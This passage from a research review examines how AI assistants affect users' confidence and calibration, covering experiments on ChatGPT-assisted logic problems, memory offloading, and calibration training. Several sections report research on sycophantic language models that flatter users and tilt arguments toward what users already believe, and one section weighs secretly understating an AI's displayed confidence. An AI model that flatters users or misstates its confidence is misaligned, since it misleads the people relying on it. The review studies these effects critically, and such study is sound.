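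If users learn that the display understates the AI's certainty, they might stop learning from it. Someone who reads "75%" as "almost certain" may no longer treat it as an example of how sure to be. The participants who became better calibrated about blood cells saw no right answers while using the AI, so they had little chance to discover how cautious its numbers were. Nobody has yet tested whether a cautious display still improves calibration when users know it is cautious.

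*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* rejects secretly distorting the confidence an AI states. It recommends keeping the AI's calibrated probability available and separating it from any teaching signal, which should have an explicit purpose and rules for its use. A training program could show understated confidence only on old cases, where no patient depends on the answer, and show the calibrated probability in real work. Teachers might also avoid the distortion by choosing cases that are hard for the AI, so that its calibrated probabilities are moderate. Nobody has tested this, and a novice who practised only on hard cases might become underconfident on easy ones.

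If the cautious display taught only general caution, as the evidence suggests, a plain warning might work just as well. Bornstein and Zickafoose's students became much less overconfident after reading an accurate warning that most people are overconfident. The blood-cell experiment had no group that received such a warning, so it can't show that copying an AI's numbers works any better.

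## What using an assistant does to people's judgement of themselves

Chatbots often answer without stating a probability, so their users have no number to copy. Using a chatbot can still change how people judge themselves, because it changes the evidence they base that judgement on.

People can't observe their own accuracy directly, so they infer it from signs such as how hard a problem felt, how long they hesitated and whether they caught any mistakes. Someone who changed their mind twice, for example, has reason to doubt their answer. A person who pastes the problem into a chatbot instead of working through it gets a complete answer within seconds, and a wrong answer may read as smoothly as a right one. Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing part of a mental task to an outside aid.

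Reading a fluent answer may also feel like understanding the subject. Colombatto and colleagues cite experiments in which people who looked things up online became more confident in their own knowledge, apparently because they mistook what they had found for what they knew. Koch describes an experiment with 301 people in which longer explanations from a language model made users more confident in its answers but no better at telling which were right. That experiment measured users' confidence in the AI, not in themselves. Koch also cites research in which explanations improved people's metacognition by showing them where their reasoning differed from the AI's.

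### Logic problems with ChatGPT

The main evidence on this question is an expanded version of the research on logic problems mentioned earlier. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people solved 20 problems from the US law school admission test.

In the first study, 246 people had to send ChatGPT at least one prompt about each problem. On average, they got 13.0 problems right but thought they had got 16.5 right. In an earlier study, 3,543 people who did the same problems without AI averaged 9.5. Most of the ChatGPT users did little checking. 59% described relying heavily on the AI, and about three quarters of all prompts largely repeated the question.

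The second study included its own comparison group and promised everyone a bonus for estimating their score accurately.

| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Own estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in right answers | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 83 | 73 |
| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.62 | 0.61 |

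People with ChatGPT solved more problems than people who worked alone, and their estimates of their scores were higher by about the same amount, so they overestimated their scores no more. Both groups were equally poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The second study therefore does not support the title of Aalto University's news article about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

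The ratings for individual answers even suggest less overconfidence with AI. The group using ChatGPT had an average confidence of about 85 and got 67% of answers right, a gap of 18 points. The group without it had an average confidence of about 75 and got 49% right, a gap of 27 points. However, participants gave these ratings on a slider from "unsure" to "certain", which they may not have read as a percentage.

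The ChatGPT users may mainly have overrated the AI. People in the first study thought ChatGPT alone would have solved almost 18 of the problems, though in the researchers' tests it averaged 13.7. Anyone who copied its answers and believed it was that good would overestimate their own score too.

### The link between skill and self-assessment

Fernandes and colleagues also examined the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which poor performers overestimate themselves most and strong performers may underestimate themselves. Their model describes actual and estimated scores with two equations:

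actual share right = Φ(θ)

estimated share right = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

Here θ is the person's skill at the task, and Φ (the cumulative normal distribution) converts any number into a share between 0 and 1. The bias, b, is above zero if people generally overestimate themselves. If the noise, σ, is 1, everyone's estimate is off by the same amount on the skill scale. If σ is larger, estimates differ less than skill does, so weak performers overestimate themselves more than strong ones, which is the Dunning-Kruger pattern.

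The last two columns of the table apply the researchers' central figures to two imaginary people, one who solves 10 problems and one who solves 16.

| Group | b | σ | Estimate if 10 right | Estimate if 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier study, no AI | 0.23 | 1.78 | 11.0 | 14.5 |
| First study, ChatGPT | 0.45 | 1.01 | 13.4 | 18.0 |
| Second study, no AI | 0.75 | 1.53 | 13.8 | 17.0 |
| Second study, ChatGPT | 0.63 | 1.13 | 14.2 | 18.1 |

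With ChatGPT, σ was close to 1 in both studies, and Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared. The first two rows come from different studies and differ sharply, with strong performers underestimating themselves without AI and overestimating themselves with it. Within the second study, the groups with and without AI are much more alike, and the plausible ranges for σ overlap (1.18 to 1.96 without AI and 0.93 to 1.36 with it).

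The model's measure of skill, θ, also reflects a person's own reasoning in the group without AI, but what the person and ChatGPT achieved together in the group with it, where scores varied less between people. The researchers did not test the ChatGPT users without it, so the result can't show whether the less able ones knew they were less able.

In both studies, people who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (r = 0.21 and 0.20).

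### Handing over memory, judgement or both

AI help can also leave people underconfident. In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) asked people to make diagnostic decisions with varying support for memory and judgement. Confidence matched accuracy best among people who worked unaided. Those who handed over the judgement became overconfident, while those who handed over both memory and judgement became underconfident.

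One possible explanation is that people who still had to remember the details felt that the decision was theirs and took credit for the AI's judgement. Those who neither remembered the details nor made the judgement may have felt they had contributed too little to be sure of the result.

Accuracy may also have changed more than confidence did. If support raises someone's accuracy from 60% to 85% and their confidence from 60% to 75%, they end up 10 points underconfident, even though their confidence rose and their view of their own ability may not have changed.

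Whether people overestimate or underestimate themselves matters because, as Cheatle and Banks note, underconfident people are more prone to accepting a machine's advice too readily (automation bias). If handing over a whole task makes people doubt themselves, they may hand over more of the next one.

### People who choose to ask for advice

Outside the laboratory, people usually decide for themselves whether to consult an AI, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Colombatto and colleagues ran their event-planning task both with and without this choice. In their first study, 200 people could ask for AI advice on each of four events, and they did so 81% of the time. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people either to receive advice on the middle two events or to plan all four alone.

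The researchers scored each plan by how many steps of a model answer it included. In the first study, plans made with advice included 55% of the steps, compared with 27% for plans made without it. Among people who asked for advice, those who had been more confident in themselves wrote slightly less complete plans. Among those who declined it, more confident people wrote slightly more complete plans, though this could have been due to chance. The difference between these two patterns was barely significant (p = 0.046).

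The second study did not replicate this result. More confident people wrote slightly more complete plans, and receiving advice did not significantly change that link (p = 0.154).

The results could differ because people in the first study chose whether to get advice. Those who asked for it tended to be less sure of themselves and more sure of the AI, and those who declined may have included experienced planners with good reason to be confident. The first study therefore compared different kinds of people as well as different ways of working, while random assignment made the groups in the second study similar from the start. The second study's non-significant result doesn't prove that advice has no effect, but the first study alone is weak evidence that it has one.

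The first result also may not show damage to self-knowledge, because participants rated their confidence before they saw any advice. The advice couldn't have distorted those ratings, but it did change the plans. The AI's text was very detailed, and confident people copied less of it, so their plans would have tended to include fewer steps. That could produce the weaker link even if everyone had judged their own planning ability perfectly.

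Advice also did not make everyone more confident. In the second study, average self-confidence after planning was the same with and without advice, once the researchers adjusted for initial confidence. But people's self-confidence ratings after the task followed their earlier ratings less closely if they had received advice (a slope of 0.68, compared with 0.79). This suggests that any increase in confidence was mainly among people who had started out unsure.

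The second study gives clearer evidence that advice reduces checking. The researchers secretly removed three important steps from the AI's text for each event. People who received this advice included 18% of the missing steps in their plans, while people who worked alone included 25%.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

An assistant also gives people something to say when they know nothing about a question. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this by choosing questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer.

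In the first two experiments, people declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions when they had no AI, but only 6% and 3% when they could consult one. The other three experiments also varied whether money was at stake. When it was, people gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Share of questions declined | No stakes, no AI | No stakes, AI | Stakes, no AI | Stakes, AI |
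|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 (advice on request) | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Study 3 (advice on request, reminders of stakes) | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Study 4 (advice shown automatically) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In Study 2, with no money at stake, AI advice raised average confidence from 30 to 76, while the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%. Putting money at stake made people consult the AI less often and answer more accurately, but they still declined far fewer questions than people without AI.

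Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people could not have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and it was not foolish to expect an AI to know the answers, since the more capable models the researchers tried often got all but the hardest question right. The participants clearly trusted the AI too much in this case, but they may still have known that they could not have answered alone. Asking them to rate their confidence in themselves and in the AI separately would have shown whether they did.

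### Assistants that agree with the user

Language models tend to flatter users and support what they already think, which researchers call sycophancy. This could make people more certain even if they reason well. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a rational person who sees examples that fit their theory but assumes the examples are typical of the world.

Suppose someone is trying to guess the rule behind some number sequences. They are 50% sure that the numbers must rise by two each time, but in fact any rising sequence fits. An assistant then gives them three examples, all of which rise by two. If one in ten rising sequences does so, the true rule would produce three such examples at random only once in 1,000 times. Someone who treats the examples as random should therefore become 99.9% sure of the wrong rule, but the examples were not random. In the paper's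 experiment, people who were shown random sequences saw some that contradicted their expectations, while people with a sycophantic AI did not.

An AI's agreement may also affect how people handle personal disputes. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies with 1,604 people. In one, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with either an agreeing or a non-agreeing AI. The agreeing AI left people less willing to repair the relationship than the non-agreeing one did. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that this comparison can't show how either AI compares with having no AI.

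Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment did include people who decided without AI, and its result was more reassuring. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included investing money and forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after chatting with an AI. The AI was either an ordinary one or one that the researchers had told to be more sycophantic.

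The ordinary AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's first leaning than against it, but it still moved people away from that leaning. People who had leaned in opposite directions made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the opposite. The more sycophantic AI weakened this effect but did not push people further apart than having no chat. Apparently, even a sycophantic assistant can raise enough points people hadn't considered to shift their choices.

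On questions with a right answer, the ordinary AI raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations and confidence by 0.14. Accuracy and confidence are on different scales, so the similar figures don't show whether calibration got better or worse. Someone can also move towards the other side and still be too sure of their new position, so a shift in choices doesn't measure calibration either.

An assistant may do harm only if it agrees with users more strongly than standard models do. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models did not affect political attitudes in the research for "Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence", a 2025 paper by Rathje and colleagues, but more explicitly sycophantic or critical models sometimes did.

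### What people expect of themselves without the AI

Most of these results concern answers people gave with an AI's help, but some researchers have asked people how well they would do without it.

*AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration* (Ballotti, 2026) studied students who had watched a statistics lecture. They worked through practice problems with constant access to AI, delayed access or none, and then predicted their scores on a test they would take unaided. Students with constant access predicted lower scores than those without AI, while delayed access made no significant difference. This contrasts with earlier research on hints, which had suggested that people take credit for success they owe to outside help.

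These students did not become overconfident, and they may have been right to expect less of themselves. Ballotti concludes that practising with AI harmed test performance, though the dissertation's abstract also mentions a small positive effect on learning. If both predictions and scores fell, the students' calibration may not have changed much.

Participants in Fernandes and colleagues' first study also judged their own ability separately from the AI's. Before they started, they thought they could solve an average of 11.6 of the 20 problems without AI, and their average estimate was the same after they had used ChatGPT. This was probably somewhat too high, since people who worked alone in the second study solved an average of 9.7. But those people thought they had solved 13.6, so using ChatGPT does not seem to have inflated people's view of their own ability.

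Colombatto and colleagues measured self-confidence again before the fourth event, which everyone planned alone. Self-confidence had fallen slightly since the first event, by the same amount whether or not people had received advice in between.

People also predict how long a task will take more accurately when they work alone than when they use AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied short tasks such as simple sums and editing. People expected to need 99 seconds on average when working alone, and those who did so took 94. They expected to need 43 seconds with an AI chatbot, but those who used one took 86. They also expected unaided work to take slightly more effort than it did. Using AI made people overestimate its speed even more, and those who had just used it chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone.

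In all of these experiments, people's view of themselves stayed about the same or became more modest, while they often thought too highly of the AI. But their exposure to the AI was brief. Colombatto and colleagues gave advice on only two events, and Fernandes and colleagues' participants used ChatGPT for less than an hour on average. Months of daily use could have a different effect, especially if people's skills change.

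### Losing a skill and losing track of it

Bastani and colleagues studied longer use in a field experiment with 994 students over a school term. According to Koch, students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted GPT-4 tutor scored 48% higher than a control group during practice, but 17% lower on a later test without the tutor. A second version, with safeguards to protect learning, raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the lower test scores.

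These scores show that students with the unrestricted tutor learned less, but not whether the students knew it. Finding that out would require comparing each student's predicted score with their actual score.

The same distinction applies to professionals. PsyPost's *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* describes a review by Cash and colleagues, who argue that skills decay without practice. They say doctors, for example, might become worse at diagnosis if they rely on automated imaging without examining the underlying data. Research on endoscopists, who look for growths inside the gut, has raised the same concern.

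Suppose an endoscopist working without AI finds 80% of growths and knows that this is their rate. The table shows what might happen after a year of working with AI.

| After a year with AI | Growths found alone | Own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill and knows it | 70% | 70% |
| Lost skill without noticing | 70% | 80% |
| Kept the skill but now overrates it | 80% | 90% |

The first doctor has a problem with skill but not with calibration, and has good reason to ask for help or more practice. The second is overconfident because their estimate of their own skill was right a year ago but is now out of date. They may be no worse at self-monitoring than before. Endoscopists rarely find out about growths they missed, so nothing may prompt them to revise the estimate. Only the third doctor has revised their estimate and made it less accurate, perhaps by taking credit for the AI's work.

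A fall in skill can also look like a fall in self-monitoring, because discrimination depends partly on skill. If discrimination is lower after AI use, researchers can't distinguish the two explanations without also measuring unaided skill.

### Koch's account of decoupling

Koch offers a single explanation for many of these findings, called AI-mediated metacognitive decoupling. It has four variables: the quality of the work people produce, their understanding, their assessment of themselves and their calibration. Without tools, the first three tend to rise and fall together. With AI, Koch argues, they come apart in three ways:

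- Output improves much more than understanding does.
- People's self-assessment follows their output.
- Calibration gets worse or fails to improve.

Bastani and colleagues' results are strong evidence for the first claim. The students' work improved while they had the tutor, but their later test scores fell.

The second claim depends on what people are assessing. In Fernandes and colleagues' second study, people with ChatGPT solved 3.6 more problems than people without it, and their estimates of how many they had solved were 3.5 higher. Their estimates of the joint result rose with output, as sensible estimates should. For Koch's account to hold, people's estimates of their own unaided ability must also rise. Those estimates did not change in the first study, and students with constant AI access in Ballotti's experiment lowered theirs.

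The third claim is hard to refute because it allows calibration either to worsen or to stay the same. Koch illustrates it with Fernandes and colleagues' first study, in which he says the self-assessment gap widened with AI. Their second study, which had its own comparison group, found no widening.

Koch predicts less decoupling when people have expertise, outside feedback or time to reflect, and more when their confidence comes from fluent text or the AI's apparent certainty. Koch does not claim that everyone who uses AI becomes overconfident, and acknowledges that the direct evidence covers few kinds of task and that several of the studies are relevant to only part of the model.

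This flexibility lets the account accommodate both overconfidence and underconfidence, but also makes it easy to fit to results after the fact. A real test would have to establish where people's confidence comes from before measuring how it changes. Koch does make one prediction that experiments could check directly: explanations that only sound fluent will raise confidence more than calibration, while explanations that show people where their reasoning differs from the AI's will improve calibration.

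## Feedback and prompts aimed at the user's own confidence

Developers build most AI assistants to answer questions, so any change in how users judge themselves is a side effect. Some researchers have designed feedback and prompts specifically to change users' confidence in their own answers.

In the simplest version, a computer without AI can give people the kind of performance feedback that a researcher gave Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees. *Automated calibration training for forecasters* (Stone, Luu and colleagues, 2023) tested individual feedback of this kind in two experiments, one on predicting baseball games and one on a more controlled forecasting task. Sports suit this training because the results arrive quickly and nobody disputes them.

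People don't necessarily learn from automated feedback. The app that Gruetzemacher and colleagues tested modestly improved calibration, but Martin and Mandel's automated scores did not. An AI assistant complicates this, because users then have to weigh their own confidence against the AI's.

### Training people before they see advice

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of whether people use an AI's advice better if their own confidence is calibrated first. Its three studies used the same income prediction task as Li and colleagues' experiment.

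The researchers measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0.19 means a gap of 19 percentage points. The calibration error in the Brier score is similar but squares the gaps.

In the first study, 94 people received AI advice but no training. Those with larger calibration gaps made more wrong final decisions, both when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). Poor calibration may not have caused these mistakes, because less accurate people tend to be more overconfident and would make more mistakes with or without an AI.

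In the second study, 241 people worked without AI. The researchers compared a control group with three designs:

- **Thinking of the opposite.** Before stating their confidence, people named facts that pointed to the other answer and the likeliest reason they might be wrong.
- **Betting.** People could bet up to 10 coins on each answer, and 200 coins were worth $1.
- **Feedback.** People first answered 20 extra practice questions. After each one they saw the right answer and a label saying whether they had been overconfident, underconfident or neither. At the end they saw a graph of their calibration.

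Feedback and thinking of the opposite both led to smaller gaps than in the control group, but betting did not. People found thinking of the opposite more mentally demanding than the other designs. People in the control group had the largest gaps, yet they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in the two better-calibrated groups did, so designers can't find out whether users are well calibrated by asking them.

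All three designs also raised accuracy, which makes the smaller gaps harder to interpret. Most people are overconfident on this task, so a rise in accuracy narrows the gap even if confidence stays the same. The feedback group had seen 20 extra right answers and may have learned more about incomes. The group asked to think of the opposite saw no right answers, but they may have considered each question more carefully.

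The labels in the feedback design are also flawed because they count any right answer given with low confidence as underconfident. A perfectly calibrated person who says 60% will be right 60% of the time, and will see "underconfident" after each right answer. If they respond by raising their confidence, their calibration gets worse. The graph avoids this problem because it combines many answers.

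In the third study, Ma and colleagues gave feedback training to 57 people and no training to another 60. Everyone then made 20 predictions, answering each one before seeing the AI's answer and confidence. The trained people were better calibrated. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often chose the answer with the higher confidence. They made fewer mistakes than untrained people when the AI was right, but not when it was wrong.

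The trained group's final answers were also more accurate than the untrained group's. However, the trained group was already right 78% of the time before seeing any advice, compared with 75% for the AI, and the advice did not significantly improve their accuracy. On questions where people had first disagreed with the AI, the trained group's final answers were not significantly more accurate. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from better first answers.

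Following the more confident party can also do harm. When the AI was confident and wrong, or unsure and right, trained people made more mistakes than untrained ones. These cases made up seven of the 20 questions, even though the AI was well calibrated. It was right on six of the ten questions where its confidence averaged 60%, and wrong on one of the ten where it averaged 90%.

### A follow-up without an improvement

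*Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports two further studies with the same task and similar feedback. In the first, 128 people answered 20 questions. The researchers called people well calibrated if their average confidence was within 5 points of their accuracy. By this rule, 116 people were overconfident, 11 were well calibrated and one was underconfident.

A margin of 5 points is very narrow for 20 answers. If someone is right 60% of the time and knows it, chance alone will put them outside the margin about half the time. But chance would make people look underconfident as often as overconfident, so it can't explain why nearly everyone was overconfident.

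In the second study, 159 people received feedback on 20 questions, with a graph and an overall label, then answered 20 more without feedback. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's advice after giving a first answer, and a third had a "personalized" AI that chose how to present its advice according to the person's calibration. The table compares final answers on the first 20 questions with those on the last 20.

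| Group (53 people each) | Accuracy | Average gap | Overconfident people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% → 60% | 0.19 → 0.19 | 42 → 44 |
| AI advice after first answer | 63% → 70% | 0.19 → 0.09 | 49 → 25 |
| Personalized AI | 61% → 67% | 0.22 → 0.13 | 49 → 34 |

The people who worked alone did not improve after the feedback. This may not contradict Ma and colleagues' result, because the two studies made different comparisons. Ma and colleagues compared trained people with untrained ones, whereas Cau and Spano trained everyone and so can't show how untrained people would have done. If the feedback started to work within the first few questions, the "before" figures already include some of its benefit. Even so, 44 of the 53 people were still overconfident afterwards.

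The large apparent improvement in calibration among the groups with AI advice is based on their joint answers with the AI. In the group that answered first, the average gap was 0.16 before people saw the advice and 0.09 after it. The overconfident members of that group ended up agreeing with the AI on 88% of questions and were wrong on 86% of the questions that the AI got wrong. Cau and Spano conclude that people had mostly aligned themselves with the AI instead of assessing its advice.

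The measure favours people who copy the AI. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's confidence matched its accuracy, so anyone who copied both its answers and its confidence would have had almost no gap between confidence and accuracy. Someone who knew their own accuracy perfectly would have scored worse. If they spread 20 answers evenly over five confidence levels, each level would hold only four answers, and chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.16.

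The personalized AI did no better than the ordinary one. It had little to adapt to, because 46 of its 53 users fell into the same category and received the same treatment.

### Predicting one's own score

Feedback had clearer benefits in experiments where people predicted a total score instead of rating each answer. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026) studied whether training with such feedback would also help people decide when to use a memory aid.

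Participants dragged numbered circles off a screen in order and had to remember that certain circles belonged at particular edges. They could rely on memory and earn 10 points for each of these circles they got right, or set reminders by moving the circles near the correct edge in advance and earn between 2 and 9 points for each. Someone who gets 60% right from memory and 100% with reminders averages 6 points per circle from memory, so reminders are worthwhile only if they earn more than 6 points. People who underrate their memory will use reminders too often.

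The training took five practice rounds. Before each one, people predicted what percentage they would get right from memory. Afterwards, they saw their prediction next to their actual score and learned whether they had over- or underestimated themselves.

In the first experiment, with 164 people, those without training predicted they would get 47% right in the main task but got 65%. Trained people predicted 59% and got 70%. Predictions were off, in either direction, by an average of 26 percentage points without training and 16 with it. Untrained people were willing to use reminders that earned them 1.6 points less than the minimum they should have accepted, compared with 0.8 points less for trained people.

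The second experiment divided 416 people into four groups to find out which part of the training mattered. The table shows the size of both errors, but not their direction.

| Practice rounds included | Error in predicted accuracy | Error in reminder choice |
|---|---|---|
| Neither predictions nor feedback | 25 points | 2.4 |
| Predictions only | 28 points | 2.3 |
| Predictions and actual scores | 18 points | 1.9 |
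| Predictions, actual scores and a verdict | 19 points | 2.0 |

Making predictions without feedback did not help, but showing people their scores did. Adding a verdict such as "you overestimated your memory ability" brought no further improvement. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable because the main task tested each person's memory on only 20 circles, so even someone who knew their ability exactly would have been off by about 8 points on average.

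The evidence that training improved calibration is stronger than the evidence that it improved choices. The difference in reminder choice between the four groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), although the planned comparison between no training and full training was significant. Ngai and Gilbert had also planned to analyse the average direction of participants' errors, and in the second experiment neither participants' predictions nor their choices improved on that measure.

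The training may have raised the confidence of people who underrated themselves and lowered that of people who overrated themselves, which would leave the average almost unchanged. Most of the calibration training described earlier seems to have made people generally more cautious, so training that adjusts each person's confidence in the direction they need would be an advance. But people could make this adjustment without getting better at monitoring themselves. Someone who has just scored about 60% in five rounds can predict 60% for the next one without knowing which circles they are likely to forget.

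Better calibration does not always change what people do. Ngai and Gilbert describe a 2020 study by Engeler and Gilbert that gave people nine rounds of similar training. Their predictions improved, but they still used reminders too much. Unlike that study, the newer experiments paid a bonus to people who scored in the top half and used a revised task meant to measure reminder choices more sensitively. Without a bonus, people may prefer reminders because remembering takes effort, even if they judge their own memory accurately.

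### Feedback on how people use an assistant

An assistant could also give feedback on how people use it, without assessing their confidence. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tested this with 704 people who practised fraction calculations. Participants solved ten practice problems and saw the correct solution after each one. They then predicted their score on a six-question test and took it without AI.

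Most participants could consult a chatbot during practice that explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only when asked. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five groups: no AI, AI only, AI with feedback, AI with a reward for needing less help, or AI with both.

After each practice problem, a language model wrote feedback describing what the person had asked for, what that meant for their practice, and something to notice about their understanding. For example, it might point out that the assistant had done the working, so the person had practised reading a solution rather than producing one. The researchers told the model never to say whether an answer was right or tell people how much help to request next.

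In the reward groups, people earned 10 points for a right answer if they had asked for no help or only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer.

| Group | Complete answers requested | Test score | Actual minus predicted score (out of 6) | Discrimination (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| AI only | 18% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.70 |
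| AI and feedback | 13% | 67% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| AI and reward | 15% | 58% | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| AI, feedback and reward | 10% | 64% | 0.55 | 0.72 |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would request a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95% interval 0.22 to 1.00). It also raised the odds of getting a test question right (odds ratio 1.51, 95% interval 0.98 to 2.33). For someone with an even chance of getting a question right, this would raise that chance from 50% to 60%. The average gain in test scores was smaller, about 5 percentage points, because many people would have got nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong anyway.

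Both results passed the one-sided tests that Maier and colleagues had planned, but the intervals only just reach or include 1, the value for no effect. The reward had no significant effect on either outcome. People who got feedback did not do clearly better than those who had practised without AI, so at best feedback prevented a loss.

The feedback seems to have worked mainly by making people less likely to ask for complete answers on one problem after another. About as many people asked for at least one complete answer with feedback as with AI alone. But after asking for one, people asked again on the next problem 56% of the time with feedback and 70% of the time without it.

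People's judgement of themselves did not improve measurably. All five groups underestimated their test scores, by between half a question and one question on average. The groups did not differ significantly in this underestimation (p = 0.22) or in discrimination (p = 0.66). One of the five groups had no AI, so there was also no sign that practising with the assistant damaged self-assessment.

The researchers could have missed a small benefit. Six questions are too few to measure one person's discrimination well, and they could not calculate it at all for the 303 people who got every question right or every question wrong. Improvements in opposite directions could also have cancelled out in the average prediction error, as in Ngai and Gilbert's second experiment. But such improvements should have made people's errors less spread out, and the standard deviation was higher with feedback (1.71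 questions) than with AI alone (1.60).

The feedback changed how people behaved but not how they judged themselves. This makes sense, because it described how they had used the assistant but never compared their confidence with their accuracy. In Engeler and Gilbert's study, by contrast, people judged themselves more accurately but behaved as before. Researchers who want to improve both behavior and self-judgment would have to measure both.

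### What a calibration coach would do

These experiments suggest how an AI assistant could train its users' calibration. It would follow six steps:

1. **Ask for an answer and a confidence level before showing its own.** Otherwise the record would mix the user's judgement with the AI's. The coach should save the number immediately, because people misremember it. Ngai and Gilbert's participants later recalled their predictions as closer to their actual scores than they had been.
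2. **Score the judgement against a known answer.** The coach would keep the score for the record instead of calling a single answer overconfident or underconfident.
3. **Show a personal curve.** The user's calibration graph should show how many answers each point is based on.
4. **Vary the subjects.** The questions should include the user's own field, with a separate curve for each subject.
5. **Point out the shared structure.** Learners may not notice that a lesson from one subject applies to another (recognition failure). The coach could tell an engineer that their estimates of rock strength were too certain in the same way as their answers about geography.
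6. **Test the user without help.** The test should use new questions, with no AI and no feedback, and some of it should come weeks later. It should measure discrimination separately from calibration error, to show whether the user has learned more than general caution.

The coach should also avoid displaying its own confidence during training unless it does so for a purpose, since users may copy it.

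The table shows how far researchers have tested each step.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Judgement before advice | Ma and colleagues and Cau and Spano used this order but did not test whether it teaches calibration better than showing the advice first |
| Scoring against known answers | Improved predictions in Ngai and Gilbert's experiments; did not improve calibration in Martin and Mandel's |
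| Personal curve | Ma and colleagues found smaller gaps than in untrained people; Cau and Spano found no improvement without AI |
| Varied subjects | Adams and Adams found better calibration on a new task, but with only 16 people |
| Pointing out the shared structure | Bornstein and Zickafoose's reminder reduced overconfidence in a new subject but did not improve discrimination |
| Test without help | Maier and colleagues and Cau and Spano tested people straight after training, not weeks later |

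None of these studies combined all six steps or had an AI discuss a person's calibration with them. Maier and colleagues did show that a language model can write personal notes after every problem and that such notes can change what people do. A coach could use the same method to explain a calibration curve.

### How many answers a coach needs

A coach can easily mistake luck for poor calibration. If someone has a probability p of getting each question right, their score on n questions varies by chance with a standard error of:

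√(p × (1 − p) / n)

At 80% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.16 / 20), or about 9 percentage points, after 20 answers, and about 4 points after 100. The table gives the range in which the score falls about 95% of the time.

| Answers | Standard error | Likely score of someone who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9 points | 62% to 98% |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 72% to 88% |
| 250 | 2.5 points | 75% to 85% |
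| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 78% to 82% |

Suppose a user is perfectly calibrated and states 80% confidence in every answer. After 20 answers, there is a 40% chance that the share they got right will be at least 10 percentage points away from 80%, and a coach that relied on that figure would give them bad advice. After 100 answers, the chance is only about 2%.

A calibration curve needs many more answers than an average. If a user spreads 100 answers evenly over five levels of confidence, each point on the curve is based on 20 answers and has a standard error of up to 11 points. Reducing the standard error to 4 points at the 80% level takes 100 answers at that level, or 500 in total if the user spreads them evenly. Separate curves for five subjects would take 2,500 answers. At ten questions a day, that is more than eight months, during which the user's knowledge and confidence may both change.

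Large calibration errors show up in fewer answers than small ones. Someone who says 80% and is right 50% of the time will usually look overconfident within 20 answers. Short training may therefore be enough to correct severe overconfidence, but not small errors.

A coach could reduce the problem by starting with the typical curve of similar users and moving towards the individual's curve as answers accumulate. It would give fewer false alarms but be slow to recognize an unusual person. In a group like Cau and Spano's, where nearly everyone was overconfident, it would at first tell the rare underconfident person to be more cautious.

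### When the AI has to supply the right answers

The coach's second step requires known answers, which general knowledge quizzes have but many questions people ask an assistant do not. The coach could use its own answers as the key, but then it would measure how often the user agrees with the AI rather than how often the user is right.

Take questions with two possible answers. If the person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree with probability:

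p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

The second term covers the cases where both are wrong and so give the same answer. The table shows what would happen to people who are perfectly calibrated.

| Person right | AI right | Mistakes | Agreement | How the person would appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | Unrelated | 79% | Well calibrated |
| 80% | 90% | Unrelated | 74% | 6 points overconfident |
| 90% | 80% | Unrelated | 74% | 16 points overconfident |
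| 80% | 90% | AI wrong only where the person is too | 90% | 10 points underconfident |
| 90% | 90% | Person copies every answer | 100% | 10 points underconfident |

An AI that is nearly always right makes a good answer key, but one that makes more mistakes causes problems, which are worst for experts who know more than the AI. The person in the third row is right more often than the AI, yet the coach would advise them to trust themselves much less.

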